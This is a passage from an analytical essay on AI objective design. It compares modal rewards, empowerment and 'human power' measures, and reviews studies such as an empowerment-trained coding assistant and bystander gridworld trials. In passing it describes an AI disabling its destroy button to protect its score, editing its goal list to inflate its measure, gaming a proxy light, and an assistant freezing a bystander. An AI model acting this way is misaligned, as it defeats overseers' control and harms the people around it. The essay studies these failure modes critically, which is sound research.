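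Logicians make a similar distinction. A formula in linear temporal logic describes a single trajectory, for example by requiring the visitor to come home again and again. Computation tree logic also describes the branches leading off a trajectory, so it can require that a path home exist at every step. "Enter and stay" meets that requirement in World 1 but not in World 2, whereas any linear formula is either true of it in both worlds or false in both. Skalse and Abate point out that linear temporal logic is therefore not modal in their sense, although logicians classify it as a modal logic.

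### Tasks and the rewards that convey them

Reward functions also have limits in a single known world. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she writes. One task Alice can't express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. She wants going only north and going only east to be equally good, and both to be better than any mixture. But if both directions are optimal from every square, Bob can switch between them as often as he likes and earn just as much reward.

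Memory would solve this problem, because a reward that depended on Bob's previous move could be higher when he repeated it. Memory wouldn't solve the locked-door problem.

Abel and colleagues also prove that Alice may be able to express a task in each of several worlds separately even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. They conclude that she needs to know exactly which world Bob will be in. In their result, Alice ranks the policies the same way in every world. A modal task is harder still, because the correct ranking changes from one world to another.

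They recommend separating what a task is from how Alice conveys it to Bob, and treating reward as a way to convey it. This seems the right response to the sceptic. A list of rooms with bad locks can convey "don't get trapped" to an agent that never leaves one building. In a different building the list no longer applies, so the agent needs the instruction itself.

### Writing the lock into the outcome

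The sceptic can reply that the outcomes were badly described. Being in the room with a door that opens is a different state from being in the room with a door that doesn't, and a reward function can penalise the second without penalising the first. This always works, because any modal reward becomes an ordinary one if the description of every state includes the whole transition function. The sceptic is therefore right mathematically, but the designer has to do more work.

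A building with twenty doors, each of which may or may not lock, has over a million possible versions. The reward function has to give the right number for every room in every version. Nobody would write out that table instead of a rule like "−1 if there is no way back", which restates the modal task. Skalse and Abate similarly object that, even in one environment, a designer would have to list by hand every state from which the agent can return, when the point of reinforcement learning is to give agents tasks in worlds that nobody has mapped.

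Rewarding the agent for a simple sign that the visitor can leave is risky. Suppose the designer rewards the agent whenever a light on the lock is green, meaning the door is unlocked. The agent could keep the light green while a wardrobe blocks the door, and it would avoid a locked room with an easy way out through the window. No single feature of the room reliably shows whether the visitor can leave, because that depends on the whole map.

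Redescribing outcomes also causes trouble for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which was used to justify utility functions. The theorem requires a person to rank every gamble over outcomes. If one outcome is "the library, chosen when the garden was available", the person must rank a gamble that delivers this outcome by coin toss, which is impossible because the outcome includes a choice. A defender can exclude the impossible gambles, but then has to show that the theorem still holds without them. Skalse and Abate note that a similar result, Harsanyi's theorem, can fail if there are infinitely many outcomes and only some of the gambles over them are available. This problem affects only the derivation, so a designer can still use a utility function that no theorem supports.

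An agent could also learn the modal facts for itself. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent keeps separate estimates, called affordances, of how well it could do at things it isn't currently trying to do, such as going home. The agent multiplies its ordinary reward by a number that is close to 0 when its estimate for going home is close to 0, so it gets almost no reward in places it can't get home from.

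To follow an instruction to avoid states close to danger, the agent subtracts a penalty based on an estimate of how quickly it could reach something unsafe. With a discount factor of 0.7, the penalty is 1 for a danger it could reach on the next step and 0.34 for one four steps away. This might help the agent cope with moving from a simulation to the real world, where the risks may be greater than in the simulation. Skalse and Abate haven't tested the method, and they worry that the agent would seldom explore the routes it needs to know about, because it doesn't plan to use them.

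### Mixing power with learned preferences

A design can combine a measure of power with an estimate of what people want. In Heitzig and Potham's compromise with assistance games, the AI weights each goal by its current estimate of the probability that the person holds it, instead of weighting all goals equally.

Suppose an AI can take a visitor straight to the library, where the door locks behind them, or leave them in the courtyard. The courtyard's signs are unreliable, so a visitor left there reaches the room they want only 80% of the time. With the exponent ζ = 2, the courtyard scores 0.8² = 0.64 whichever of the three rooms the visitor wants. The library scores p, the AI's probability that the visitor wants the library. At first p is 1/3, so the AI leaves them in the courtyard.

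Then the AI sees the visitor end up in the library once. It knows that visitors reach the room they want 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so p rises to 0.8. The next time, it takes the visitor to the library and lets the door lock.

Heitzig and Potham would control this by adjusting how fast the AI learns and unlearns. Suppose the AI decides each morning, after its beliefs have moved halfway back to equal weights overnight. The morning after the first visit, p is 0.57. Even if the visitor ends up in the library every day, the morning value of p levels off at about 0.63, so the AI never locks them in. If it forgot slightly less, it eventually would. The designer chooses the rate, and a small change in it can determine whether the visitor keeps their options.

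This AI gives up on the courtyard sooner than one that maximises the visitor's chance of getting what they want, which would give it up only once p exceeded 0.8. The exponent gives less weight to an unreliable choice, even after the AI has begun to learn people's goals.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) starts with the goal of increasing a person's well-being over time, as estimated by the AI, and adds limits on how the AI may change the person. It describes preferences as layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, that all change through contact with the AI. The AI must not put these layers in conflict, shift them too far or too fast, or make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. It must also leave the person broadly satisfied, at the end, with how things went.

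The AI should preserve a person's options when its estimates of their preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable, and it should give this more weight the less confident it is. Preserving options is therefore a fallback, and it offers no protection when the AI is confidently wrong. It is also the only one of the five limits that Kanwal and Tran don't express as a formula, so a designer would still have to choose a measure of options and decide how uncertain the AI must be before the limit applies.

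Their limit on influence doesn't fade in this way and is more like a modal task. It compares the person's preferences with the ones they would have developed under some baseline policy. Suppose Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist after using a recommender system. If he would have become one under the baseline policy too, the system has had no influence by this measure. If he wouldn't have, the same life may break the limit. As with the locked door, the result depends on something the trajectory doesn't include.

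A different kind of hybrid keeps the AI's ordinary goal but forbids the AI to let human power fall below some level. This can lead to different choices than giving power a large weight. Suppose the AI has three plans, can't randomise between them, and must leave the person with at least 1 bit of power.

| Plan | Help to the user | Power left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 6 | 1 |
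| Bold | 9 | 0 |

The constraint rules out the bold plan, so the AI chooses the middle plan, which is more helpful than the cautious one. If the AI instead maximises help plus w times power, it prefers the middle plan to the cautious one only if w is below 2, and to the bold one only if w is above 3, so no weight makes it choose the middle plan. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no single reward function orders policies in the same way as maximising one reward subject to a minimum for another, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the minimum. This is true even in one fully known world.

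### Differences that change what an AI does

If a designer knows the world completely and it never changes, a utility function and an unconstrained measure of human power differ mostly in notation. The designer can use the power in each state as its reward, and the AI will do the same things for the same reasons. An AI that disables its destroy button to protect its power score is behaving as a utility maximiser would, so the sceptic is right to apply the usual warnings about maximisers to it.

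The difference matters more when the AI doesn't know whether a door locks. Suppose the two small worlds are equally likely and each step in the room is worth 0.5. Under the modal reward, entering without checking is worth 0 on average, while checking first and entering only if the door opens is worth 2.25, so the AI has a reason to check. An AI with an ordinary reward of 0.5 per step in the room has no reason to check, because it never plans to leave. It would check if somebody had thought of the lock in advance and written it into the outcomes.

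Similar trouble arises when an AI learns from human ratings. People who watch recordings of a visitor reading happily in the room can't tell whether the door would open. If they give the same rating whether or not it would, a reward function fitted to their ratings will too. Skalse and Abate warn that most methods of learning rewards assume that people's judgements fit an ordinary reward function, and judgements about what someone could have done often don't. Someone would have to let the raters see whether the door opens, or give the AI the rule directly.

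Better descriptions of outcomes don't settle what an AI should do when it is 99% sure that the visitor wants the library. An AI that weights goals by their probability takes the visitor there and lets the door lock. Kanwal and Tran's AI might do the same, since at that level of confidence it has little reason to protect the visitor's other options. An AI that gives every goal equal weight leaves the visitor in the courtyard, as does one that isn't allowed to reduce the visitor's existing power. The sceptic can assign numbers to each AI's choices, but whether the visitor ends up locked in still depends on which AI is helping.

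## Whether structure alone can tell good futures from bad

An AI that gives every goal equal weight can keep the courtyard open without deciding whether a library is better than a garden. Heitzig and Potham call their approach "goal-agnostic", and their working hypothesis is that it can make an AI useful as well as safe. If they are right, designers can avoid most arguments about what people ought to want. A sceptic will suspect that other parts of the measure still depend on judgements about good and bad.

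Empowerment is a useful comparison because it leaves out goals altogether. In a November 2026 paper, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, work out how empowerment relates to human power and where it fails.

### What a visitor's route reveals

They connect the two measures through a third, which they call goal revelation. It is the amount that someone who watches a person's trajectory learns, on average, about which goal the person was pursuing. If G is the goal, X the trajectory, A the person's actions and E their empowerment, then

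B ≤ I(G; X) ≤ I(A → X) ≤ E.

I(G; X) is goal revelation. I(A → X) is directed information, which measures how much the person's actual choices affect the states that follow. At each step it includes only the actions taken so far, so an action that only responds to an event doesn't count as affecting it. Directed information can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum directed information over all the ways the person could act. Revelation can't exceed directed information, because a goal affects the world only through what the person does.

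B is a floor that comes from human power. Suppose an observer always guesses that the visitor wanted the room they ended up in. The observer is then right at least as often as the visitor succeeds. With N goals and human power I, that is at least a fraction 2^I/N of the time. If e is the remaining fraction, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability e. B is zero if the guaranteed success rate is no better than chance. The proof assumes that the goals are equally likely, that no trajectory satisfies two of them, and that the visitor hasn't already attained one at the start.

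The table applies the chain to a visitor who takes one action in the courtyard, with ζ = 2.

| Situation | Floor B | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors work, visitor enters the room they want | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Signs are right 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Doors work, visitor picks one at random | 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
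| Doors work, visitor always enters the library | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Doors are stuck, but seven light switches work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Every door leads to the wrong room | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

A visitor who picks a door at random affects where they end up, but their choice reveals nothing about what they wanted. If they would enter the library whatever their goal, they aren't using their influence over where they end up.

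### Useless switches and rewired doors

The case with the switches is a small version of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' first counterexample. Suppose an AI can make either the doors or the switches respond to the visitor, but not both, and nobody's goals involve the lights. In one step the visitor can flip one of seven switches or none, which makes eight possible results, or 3 bits. Over three steps this becomes 9 bits.

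If the AI makes the doors work instead, the visitor can enter any of three rooms at any of three moments, or stay outside. That makes ten trajectories, or 3.32 bits. An AI that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches and leaves the visitor stuck in the courtyard. Adding switches or time widens the gap without limit.

In the second counterexample, the doors work but lead to the wrong rooms. The library door leads to the garden, the garden door to the workshop, and the workshop door to the library. A visitor who follows the signs never reaches the room they want, so their goal-attainment capability is zero for every goal. But an observer who knows where the doors lead can still tell that a visitor in the garden wanted the library. Revelation and empowerment both stay at 1.58 bits because each door still leads to a different room.

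A real visitor would probably learn the new wiring after a few mistakes and then succeed every time. The counterexample assumes the visitor keeps following the signs, so it applies to people who haven't yet learned, or to a system that changes faster than they can learn. Human power covers both cases, provided the AI correctly models how quickly the visitor learns.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only goal attainment can provide a guarantee. High human power implies high revelation, directed information and empowerment, but any of those three can be high even if the visitor never gets what they want. Attainment differs because it compares the room the visitor reached with the room they wanted. Revelation doesn't change if someone swaps the labels on the goals, so it can be just as high in a sabotaged building as in a working one. An AI therefore needs to know what would count as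 success for each possible goal, even if it never learns which goal a person has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that human power, or any of the other quantities, is a safe objective by itself.

The paper also compares the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state 58% of the time, and revelation and the floor agreed 42% of the time. Both rates are far above the 2% expected from random picks, although the paper likens them to a coin flip. The state with the highest floor was also, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation. The measures therefore agree fairly well in these environments, which contain no useless switches or rewired doors. They can disagree completely when an AI chooses which interface a person has.

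For systems already in use, the paper gives a second lower bound that an operator can calculate from two averages: how often people get what they were trying for, and how many goals a typical outcome satisfies. This bound also works when goals overlap. But in the rewired building, where visitors never reach the right room, it is 0.58 bits, the same as in a building where they reach it about 77% of the time, because failing every time is also informative. An operator who uses the bound to monitor people's power should also check the success rate.

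### Which goals are on the list

Measuring attainment requires a family of goals. The only condition the 2026 version of the theory places on this family is that every state belong to at least one goal. A family containing only the goal "be anywhere at all" meets this condition, but under it everyone has zero bits of power whatever happens to them.

How the goals are divided can change what the AI does. Suppose it has to close either the library or both of the other rooms, the garden and the workshop. With one goal per room, the garden and the workshop are worth 1 bit together and the library alone is worth 0, so the AI closes the library. If the list instead has a separate goal for each of eight desks in the library, the library is worth 3 bits and the AI closes the other two rooms. This is the near-duplicates problem again, but here people can lose the garden because of a mistake in the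 list.

Details that nobody controls have the opposite effect if each goal is a single state. Suppose the AI's model starts to record whether it is raining, which happens half the time. The three rooms become six states, and the visitor can reach each with probability one half. With ζ = 2, their power is log₂(6 × ¼) = 0.58 bits, one bit less than before, although nothing has happened to them. Broader goals such as "in the library, whatever the weather" avoid this. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham advised against single-state goals partly because they cause problems when someone refines the model.

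Their later suggestion of counting every state as a goal would also make the useless switches valuable. Seven switches have 128 possible patterns, so if each pattern is a goal, the panel is worth about 7 bits and the three rooms only 1.58. An AI with these goals would again choose the panel. To avoid that, somebody has to decide that reaching a room matters more than making a pattern of lights, which is a judgement about content.

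Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. The AI then needs no data about any particular person's goals, but the list depends on what people write about. If the training text describes careers in great detail and friendships only in general terms, the list may contain hundreds of career goals and a handful about friends, and every goal counts equally.

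An AI that can change the list of goals can raise its score more easily by editing the list than by helping anyone. It could add goals that people already attain, or describe one easy goal in a thousand slightly different ways. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that an AI maximising goal attainment can game its goal family in this way, and leave the details and a proposed repair to a companion paper. Having people set the list and preventing the AI from editing it should help, but those people would then decide which abilities the AI protects.

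### Who is on the list

The measure also needs a list of people. Even if the AI's model describes how everything in the world moves, it doesn't determine whether an infant, a person in a coma or a digital mind belongs on the list. Heitzig and Potham expect this to become a problem in very large settings.

An AI has the most to gain from wrongly leaving someone out when that person has little power. Suppose Ana has 2 bits and Ben has none. With ξ = 1, the sum the AI tries to minimize is ¼ + 1 = 1.25, so aggregate power P is −0.32. If Ben is not on the list, the sum is ¼ and P is 2. Leaving out Ana instead would raise P only to 0. This happens because P gives the most weight to the weakest person, which is also how it strongly protects them. A designer can deal with this by making the list hard to change and including doubtful cases, but including too many would make the AI devote most of its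 effort to beings that may have no goals.

### Options to do harm

In this theory, any set of states can be a goal, including the states in which another person suffers. An AI that gave Ana the means to torture Ben would therefore increase her power. Heitzig and Potham answer that the AI also predicts what Ana would do and counts the power Ben would lose. Because the AI is averse to inequality, it gives extra weight to losses that leave him with very little power. They expect it to be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves. This argument is informal, so a numerical example would help test it.

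Suppose Ana and Ben can each attain a thousand goals for certain, and the AI can give Ana one more attainable goal by handing her a key or a device. With the key, she could lock Ben up for good, leaving him one attainable goal. With the device, she could cause him pain for a day without affecting anything else he can do. Freedom from pain is one of Ben's thousand goals, so using the device would leave him with 999. If ξ, η and ρ all equal 1 and we consider only the situation after Ana has decided, the AI acts as follows.

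| What Ana could do to Ben | Goals Ben has left | The AI lets her if it thinks the chance she will do it is |
|---|---|---|
| Lock him up for good | 1 | Below about one in a million |
| Cause him a day of pain | 999 | Below about 99.8% |

The measure penalizes imprisonment heavily but barely penalizes pain. To the AI, Ben's freedom from pain is worth no more than any other goal on his list, such as sitting at a particular desk. The AI's aversion to inequality doesn't protect him, because he is still almost as powerful as Ana.

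Real torture usually leaves injuries and fear that stop people from doing many other things. An AI with a good model would count those losses, but torture would then be wrong mainly because of its after-effects. A designer could also write freedom from pain into many of Ben's goals, for example by listing "reading without pain" instead of "reading", but this works because the designer already knows that pain is bad.

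The protection against imprisonment also depends on how many options people start with, and it would be weakest where they have the fewest. If Ana and Ben have only two each, a third option is worth so much to Ana that the AI gives her the key whenever it thinks the chance that she will use it is below one in three. With ξ = 3 this threshold falls to about one in ten, which is still far too high.

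To apply any of these thresholds, the AI must also predict what Ana will do. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham have it assume that people's goals may change at any time and are equally likely to be any goal on the list. If locking Ben up is one of the 1,001 goals on Ana's list, the AI expects her to want this about 0.1% of the time. That is far above one in a million, so it keeps the key. It hands over the device because 0.1% is far below 99.8%.

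The 0.1% estimate does not depend on anything about Ana. It would be the same whether she was Ben's friend or had threatened him that morning, and it would be ten times higher if the list had ten versions of the same crime. A better prediction would need evidence about what she wants, which the approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Options worth having

Some philosophers who value choice never accepted that every option makes it more valuable. According to Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously*, Joseph Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue the good. On this view, removing some bad options doesn't make citizens' autonomy less valuable, provided the state respects their basic liberties. Ana therefore loses nothing of value if nobody gives her the device.

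In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall also rejects the idea that more options are always better for a person's autonomy but, unlike Raz, argues that for some people an adequate set may have to include options that are immoral in some respect. Wall judges a set by the quality of its options as well as their number and variety. Quality depends partly on whether the options engage the person, given their own outlook, and partly on whether they are actually worthwhile. A structural measure could perhaps estimate whether options engage someone by observing which ones people take up, but it cannot estimate whether they are worthwhile.

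Wall's discussion of enticing options shows that structure alone can give an AI grounds to keep some temptations away from people. Enticing options are ones that people tend to take up once they are available, sometimes against their own plans. Suppose someone adds a casino to the courtyard, and it diverts a fraction t of the visitors heading for each of the other rooms. With ζ = 2, a visitor's power is log₂(3(1 − t)² + 1). At t = 30% this is 1.30 bits, less than the 1.58 they had without the casino. An AI maximising human power would allow the casino only if it diverted fewer than about 18% of those visitors, and it could apply this limit without being given any judgement about gambling.

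But the AI would treat a music school the same way if it diverted 30% of visitors. Some of them might later say hearing the music was the best thing that ever happened to them. Wall points out that people have an interest in carrying out their plans and also in encountering new ways of living that may change those plans. To tell the casino from the music school, the AI would have to know whether people were glad they went, or whether they were right to be glad.

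### Neutrality and its reasons

Heitzig and Potham call six of their measure's parameters normative, including the weight on the weakest person and the discount on the future, and they don't claim that the measure is free of values. They also note that philosophers have defended a duty to empower others by appealing to good consequences, moral duties and virtues, so people with different moral theories might accept it.

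On this reading, giving goals equal weight is a moral position, similar to a liberal state's refusal to favour one religion. The state can protect worship without deciding which religion is true, because it owes respect to citizens who disagree. An AI that serves millions of people has the same reason not to take sides, and a further one if it can't reliably tell what they want. Neutrality also guards against designers who are confident but mistaken. If a designer wrongly thinks gardening is a waste of time, a rule that gives it equal weight still preserves people's option to garden.

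Someone who believes that certain ways of life ruin people will object to an AI that makes those ways of life easier to pursue, and telling them that the AI is neutral doesn't answer the objection. Others doubt that neutrality suits a measure descended from Sen's work on capability. Lowry, in *Beyond Equality of What*, argues that liberal theory can't adequately answer Sen's criticisms within a conventionally neutral framework, and thinks the capability approach is right to call for public debate about well-being and the good life. If Lowry is right, Heitzig and Potham have kept Sen's attention to what people can do but dropped the debate about which of those things matter.

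A more general objection is that this approach moves the judgements rather than removing them. Designers decide which goals to list, how finely to divide them, whom to count and how to set the six parameters, instead of deciding how good each outcome is. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham described the model of people's habits and expectations as the only part of the AI's world model that depends significantly on meaning. But the list of goals seems to depend on meaning just as much, since a designer needs to know what rooms and lights mean to people to see why only one of them belongs on the list.

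The objection is correct, but moving the judgements can still be worthwhile. To put "practise a religion" on the list, a designer only has to think that a person might want to do it. People of every faith could agree on that, but they could never agree on a score for each religion. Two lists and six numbers are also short enough to publish and dispute, although a list covering everything people might want would be long. An AI still needs some judgement about content, because without it the AI would have no reason to prefer working doors to a panel of lights.

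The case of the device shows that complete neutrality isn't desirable. Hardly anyone thinks the ability to torture should count for as much as the ability to read, and a designer could exclude from the list any goal that consists in another person's suffering. The AI would then be neutral only among the remaining goals, which is closer to what liberals usually mean by neutrality. It would still need guidance on cases where people disagree about what counts as harm, such as driving a rival's shop out of business or publishing a book that some readers find blasphemous. The transition probabilities would show who loses which options in each case, but people would have to decide which of those losses the AI should prevent.

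## What would test a structural account, and what trials have found

Someone who wants an AI to protect people's options may be claiming that a measure such as empowerment or human power tracks something people value, that an AI pursuing the measure behaves well, or, most ambitiously, that such an AI behaves better than one that has learned a utility function from the same people. These claims need different tests. People might value choice a great deal and still dislike living with an AI that maximises it. An AI might also behave well while pursuing a measure nobody cares about, for instance because it rarely interferes.

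### What to settle in advance

Structural measures have many adjustable parts. A researcher who set them after seeing the results could make almost any behaviour look like a success.

| Decide beforehand | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| State description | Recording patterns of lights makes a useless panel look like a source of power |
| Goal family | Listing eight desks as eight goals makes a library outweigh a garden and a workshop |
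| Horizon | An assistant may open options for the next minute by closing them for next year |
| Model of the person | A model in which people never make mistakes favours menus that real people can't use |
| Comparison method | An untrained rival makes almost any method look good |
| Outcome measure | An AI trained to raise a score will usually raise it, whether or not anyone benefits |
| Result that would count against the account | Supporters can explain away any outcome by changing one of the entries above |

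A test of a structural account needs an outcome other than the measure itself, such as money earned, tasks finished, or whether people would choose the assistant again. Heitzig and Potham would have to settle more choices than most, because their measure by itself has six normative parameters.

### Whether people pay for choice

If people value options only as a means, they shouldn't give up anything for a choice that can't improve the result. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a game. In each round, participants chose either a "free" option, in which they picked one of two abstract pictures, or a "forced" option, in which the computer picked for them. Some pictures gave a reward more often than others, and participants had a training phase to learn which ones.

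In the first experiment, the better free picture and the forced picture paid equally often. The 58 participants took the free option 64% of the time. They preferred it even when one free picture always paid, the other never did, and the forced picture always paid. In that version, choosing could only lower their chance of winning, and they won 98.9% of the time after taking the free option instead of 100%.

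A second experiment, with 36 new participants, measured how much reward they would give up to choose freely. The better free-choice picture's reward rate stayed at 75%, while the forced picture's rate rose from block to block.

| Forced picture pays | Participants take the free option |
|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 68% of the time |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 39% |

On average they were indifferent when the forced picture paid 88% of the time, which made it worth 17% more than the free option.

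This is good evidence that many people value choosing for its own sake, but much weaker evidence that they value what empowerment measures. A participant's empowerment over the reward is 0 bits when both free pictures pay half the time, because the pick has no influence on the reward, and 1 bit when one picture always pays and the other never does. Yet participants took the free option 65% of the time in the first case and 66% in the second. Their empowerment over which picture they get is 1 bit in both cases, so the measure fits the data if the pictures count as part of the state. That fit tests the measure only if researchers decide to count the pictures before seeing the data.

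A third experiment loosened the link between people's actions and the pictures that followed. Participants then became less likely to ask for a choice after a forced round, but kept asking for one after a free round. So control seems to matter, though not in a simple way. Attitudes to risk matter too. When the researchers fitted models to each participant's behaviour, 28% of participants seemed to focus on the worst result a free choice could bring, and they wanted choice less as the risk grew.

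*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) found that people often kept a decision for themselves when delegating it was the better bet, a result more awkward for structural accounts. The 50 participants tried to pick the winning shape from a pair, to gain £10 in some rounds and to avoid losing £10 in others. They could instead delegate the choice to an algorithm, knowing its success rate and fee. Delegating was the better bet in half the rounds, but participants did it in only about 29%. They chose for themselves in 47% of the rounds where they should have delegated, and delegated in only 5% of the rounds where they should have chosen for themselves. These mistakes cost them about £0.70 a round on average.

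The winning shapes were random, so participants who kept the decision had no control over the money. The researchers asked them how accurate they believed they were, and overconfidence about having spotted a pattern didn't explain the result. People apparently gave up money just to make the choice themselves. An AI that learned this preference from watching them could keep them happy with choices that make no difference.

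The closest match to a structural measure is instrumental divergence, the degree to which different actions lead to different probabilities of each outcome (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016, *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*). Suppose one machine has a lever that gives a red token 70% of the time and a blue one otherwise, and a second lever with the odds reversed. On another machine, both levers give red 70% of the time and blue otherwise. If the tokens are worth the same, both machines have the same expected payoff. Each pull is also equally unpredictable, but the choice of lever changes the odds only on the first machine.

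Participants preferred settings with higher divergence when expected value and unpredictability were held constant. They might have just liked variety, since someone who uses both levers on the first machine sees a more even mix of colours. A second experiment was designed to rule this out by comparing playing with letting the computer play, and the results again suggested that control has value of its own.

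All three studies used trivial choices with small stakes. They support the claim that people value some kind of control, but they don't show how much a second bit of control is worth, or whether people want more of it when choosing a career or medical treatment.

### Measuring influence outside a small grid

Testing an AI also requires a way to calculate the measure in realistic settings. This is hard with text because many different strings can describe the same state. A program that counts strings would count "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two different states.

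*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a trained network to estimate how much an agent's actions influence the future. The network learns to tell the real future of a conversation or game from futures drawn at random from other runs. It makes one set of guesses from the present situation alone and another from the situation and the agent's action. The more the action improves the guesses, the more it must have influenced the future.

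In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods, true empowerment could be calculated, and its rank correlation with the estimate was 0.80 to 0.94. Estimated empowerment also rose and fell with the average reward that agents earned, both in these games and in tests of web browsing and software tool use.

That supports using empowerment to gauge an agent's general ability. It isn't evidence that the agent's users have more power, because Song and colleagues measure the AI's influence. An operator might reasonably treat a high score as a warning. The correlation with reward depends on which goals the tests contain. In theory, it holds when the goals are spread evenly over the states, but it would fail for an agent with a thousand useless switches, which would raise its empowerment without helping it earn reward.

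Success with one structural measure is weak evidence about the others. For example, a trial of an assistant that maximises empowerment would reveal little about one that maximises human power. In simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the best state by empowerment was often not the best by goal revelation, even though the simulations were about as simple as they could be, with one action, five possible outcomes and a person who always chose the best action for their goal. On average, a state offered 0.59 bits of empowerment, a trajectory revealed 0.50 bits about the person's goal, and human power guaranteed only 0.27 of those. The rank correlation between empowerment and revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes to 0.70 with eight.

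### An assistant that stops at decisions

In October 2025, Evan Ellis and colleagues tried the idea with human programmers in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their coding assistant was meant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the decisions to the person. To make training examples, they cut a finished program at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of the text after the cut. They kept the longest stretch from the start of that text whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop.

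Eighteen people took part in the main study. Each worked on one of two programming problems for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the trained assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

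| | Trained assistant | Untrained, capped assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 out of 18 people. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test of whether the trained assistant did better than chance. A two-sided test gives 0.03, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 94%. The difference in relevance was not significant.

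The acceptance rate was 31% higher for the trained assistant (p = 0.0002). A test that treats the nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent gives about that p-value, but they came from only 18 people. Participants evidently preferred to be interrupted less often, although they accepted fewer suggestions in total, about 17 each compared with 21, because the trained assistant made fewer.

Ellis and colleagues also ran a larger test in which a language model, Gemma 3, played the programmer on 554 competition problems. On average, the trained assistants raised its success rate by 192% over a baseline trained on the same programs without the probability rule. Gemma had also written the training programs, so the assistants may partly have learned to predict Gemma in particular. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also beat the baselines when a different model, Llama 3.3, played the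 programmer.

The simulations and the human study used very different thresholds. By the paper's formula, the simulated programmer's assistant learned stretches with a total probability of at least 80%. The threshold in the human study was about 6%, which people in a pilot had tended to prefer, so participants worked with an assistant that had learned to suggest well beyond the obvious. For example, a ten-token suggestion passes that threshold if each token has a probability of around 76%.

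How far any of this tests empowerment depends on the link between predictability and influence. The argument rests on

I(next token; future) = H(next token) − H(next token | future) ≤ H(next token),

where H is uncertainty in bits. If the programmer's next token is easy to predict, it can't carry much information into the future, so little is lost when the assistant writes it. The converse doesn't hold, because a token can be hard to predict and still make no difference.

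Suppose a programmer is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "sum". If the future means the program's text, this choice counts for a full bit, as much as a choice between two algorithms. If it means what the program does, the name has no effect, and the method overstates the choice's importance. Predictable choices can also matter a lot. If 95% of programmers write a line that stores users' data and 5% write one that deletes it, the uncertainty is only 0.29 bits. The assistant would learn to fill in the common line, and the few who wanted the other would have to notice that it was wrong for them. The method also covers only the next token and doesn't estimate what the person will be able to do with the finished program.

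A utility account would lead to much the same assistant. If a correct suggestion saves five seconds and a wrong one wastes three, the assistant should make a suggestion only when it is more than 37.5% likely to be right. To show that empowerment adds something, the human study would have needed to compare the assistant with one trained on which suggestions people accept, or at least with one that made equally short and infrequent suggestions. The study gives some support to the claim that an empowerment-based coding assistant behaves well and stops when it should, but almost none to the claim that it beats a learned utility. All the participants also worked on competition problems, where the goal is fixed and nobody else depends on the code.

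### Bystanders

Yang and colleagues' bystander experiments came closer to directly comparing the two kinds of account, because they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment with each assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Serves the user's goal |
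|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each row covers 100 layouts on a five-by-five grid. When the two assistants could move only nearby boxes, both did badly, and the differences between them weren't significant. When they had greater abilities, the assistant that served the user's goal was far worse for the bystander than the other one.

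Yang and colleagues suggest that it froze the bystander because the bystander kept getting in the user's way. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this, because it assumed the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's options. If so, this simplification protected the bystander, and a more accurate model might not.

The assistants also did harm by doing nothing. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave the box where it was because moving it never helped the user. A penalty that compared the result with doing nothing wouldn't discourage this.

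Every layout started with boxes close around the user and the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, so the assistant had to move obstacles away from one person in a room it shared with another. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often assistants would disempower people in ordinary shared spaces. The trained assistants were compared with one that acted at random, not with having no assistant in the room. If the random assistant sometimes froze the bystander too, that would have lowered the standard in the last row and made both trained assistants look better. Empowerment was calculated over only the next three steps, with everyone assumed to move at random after the first.

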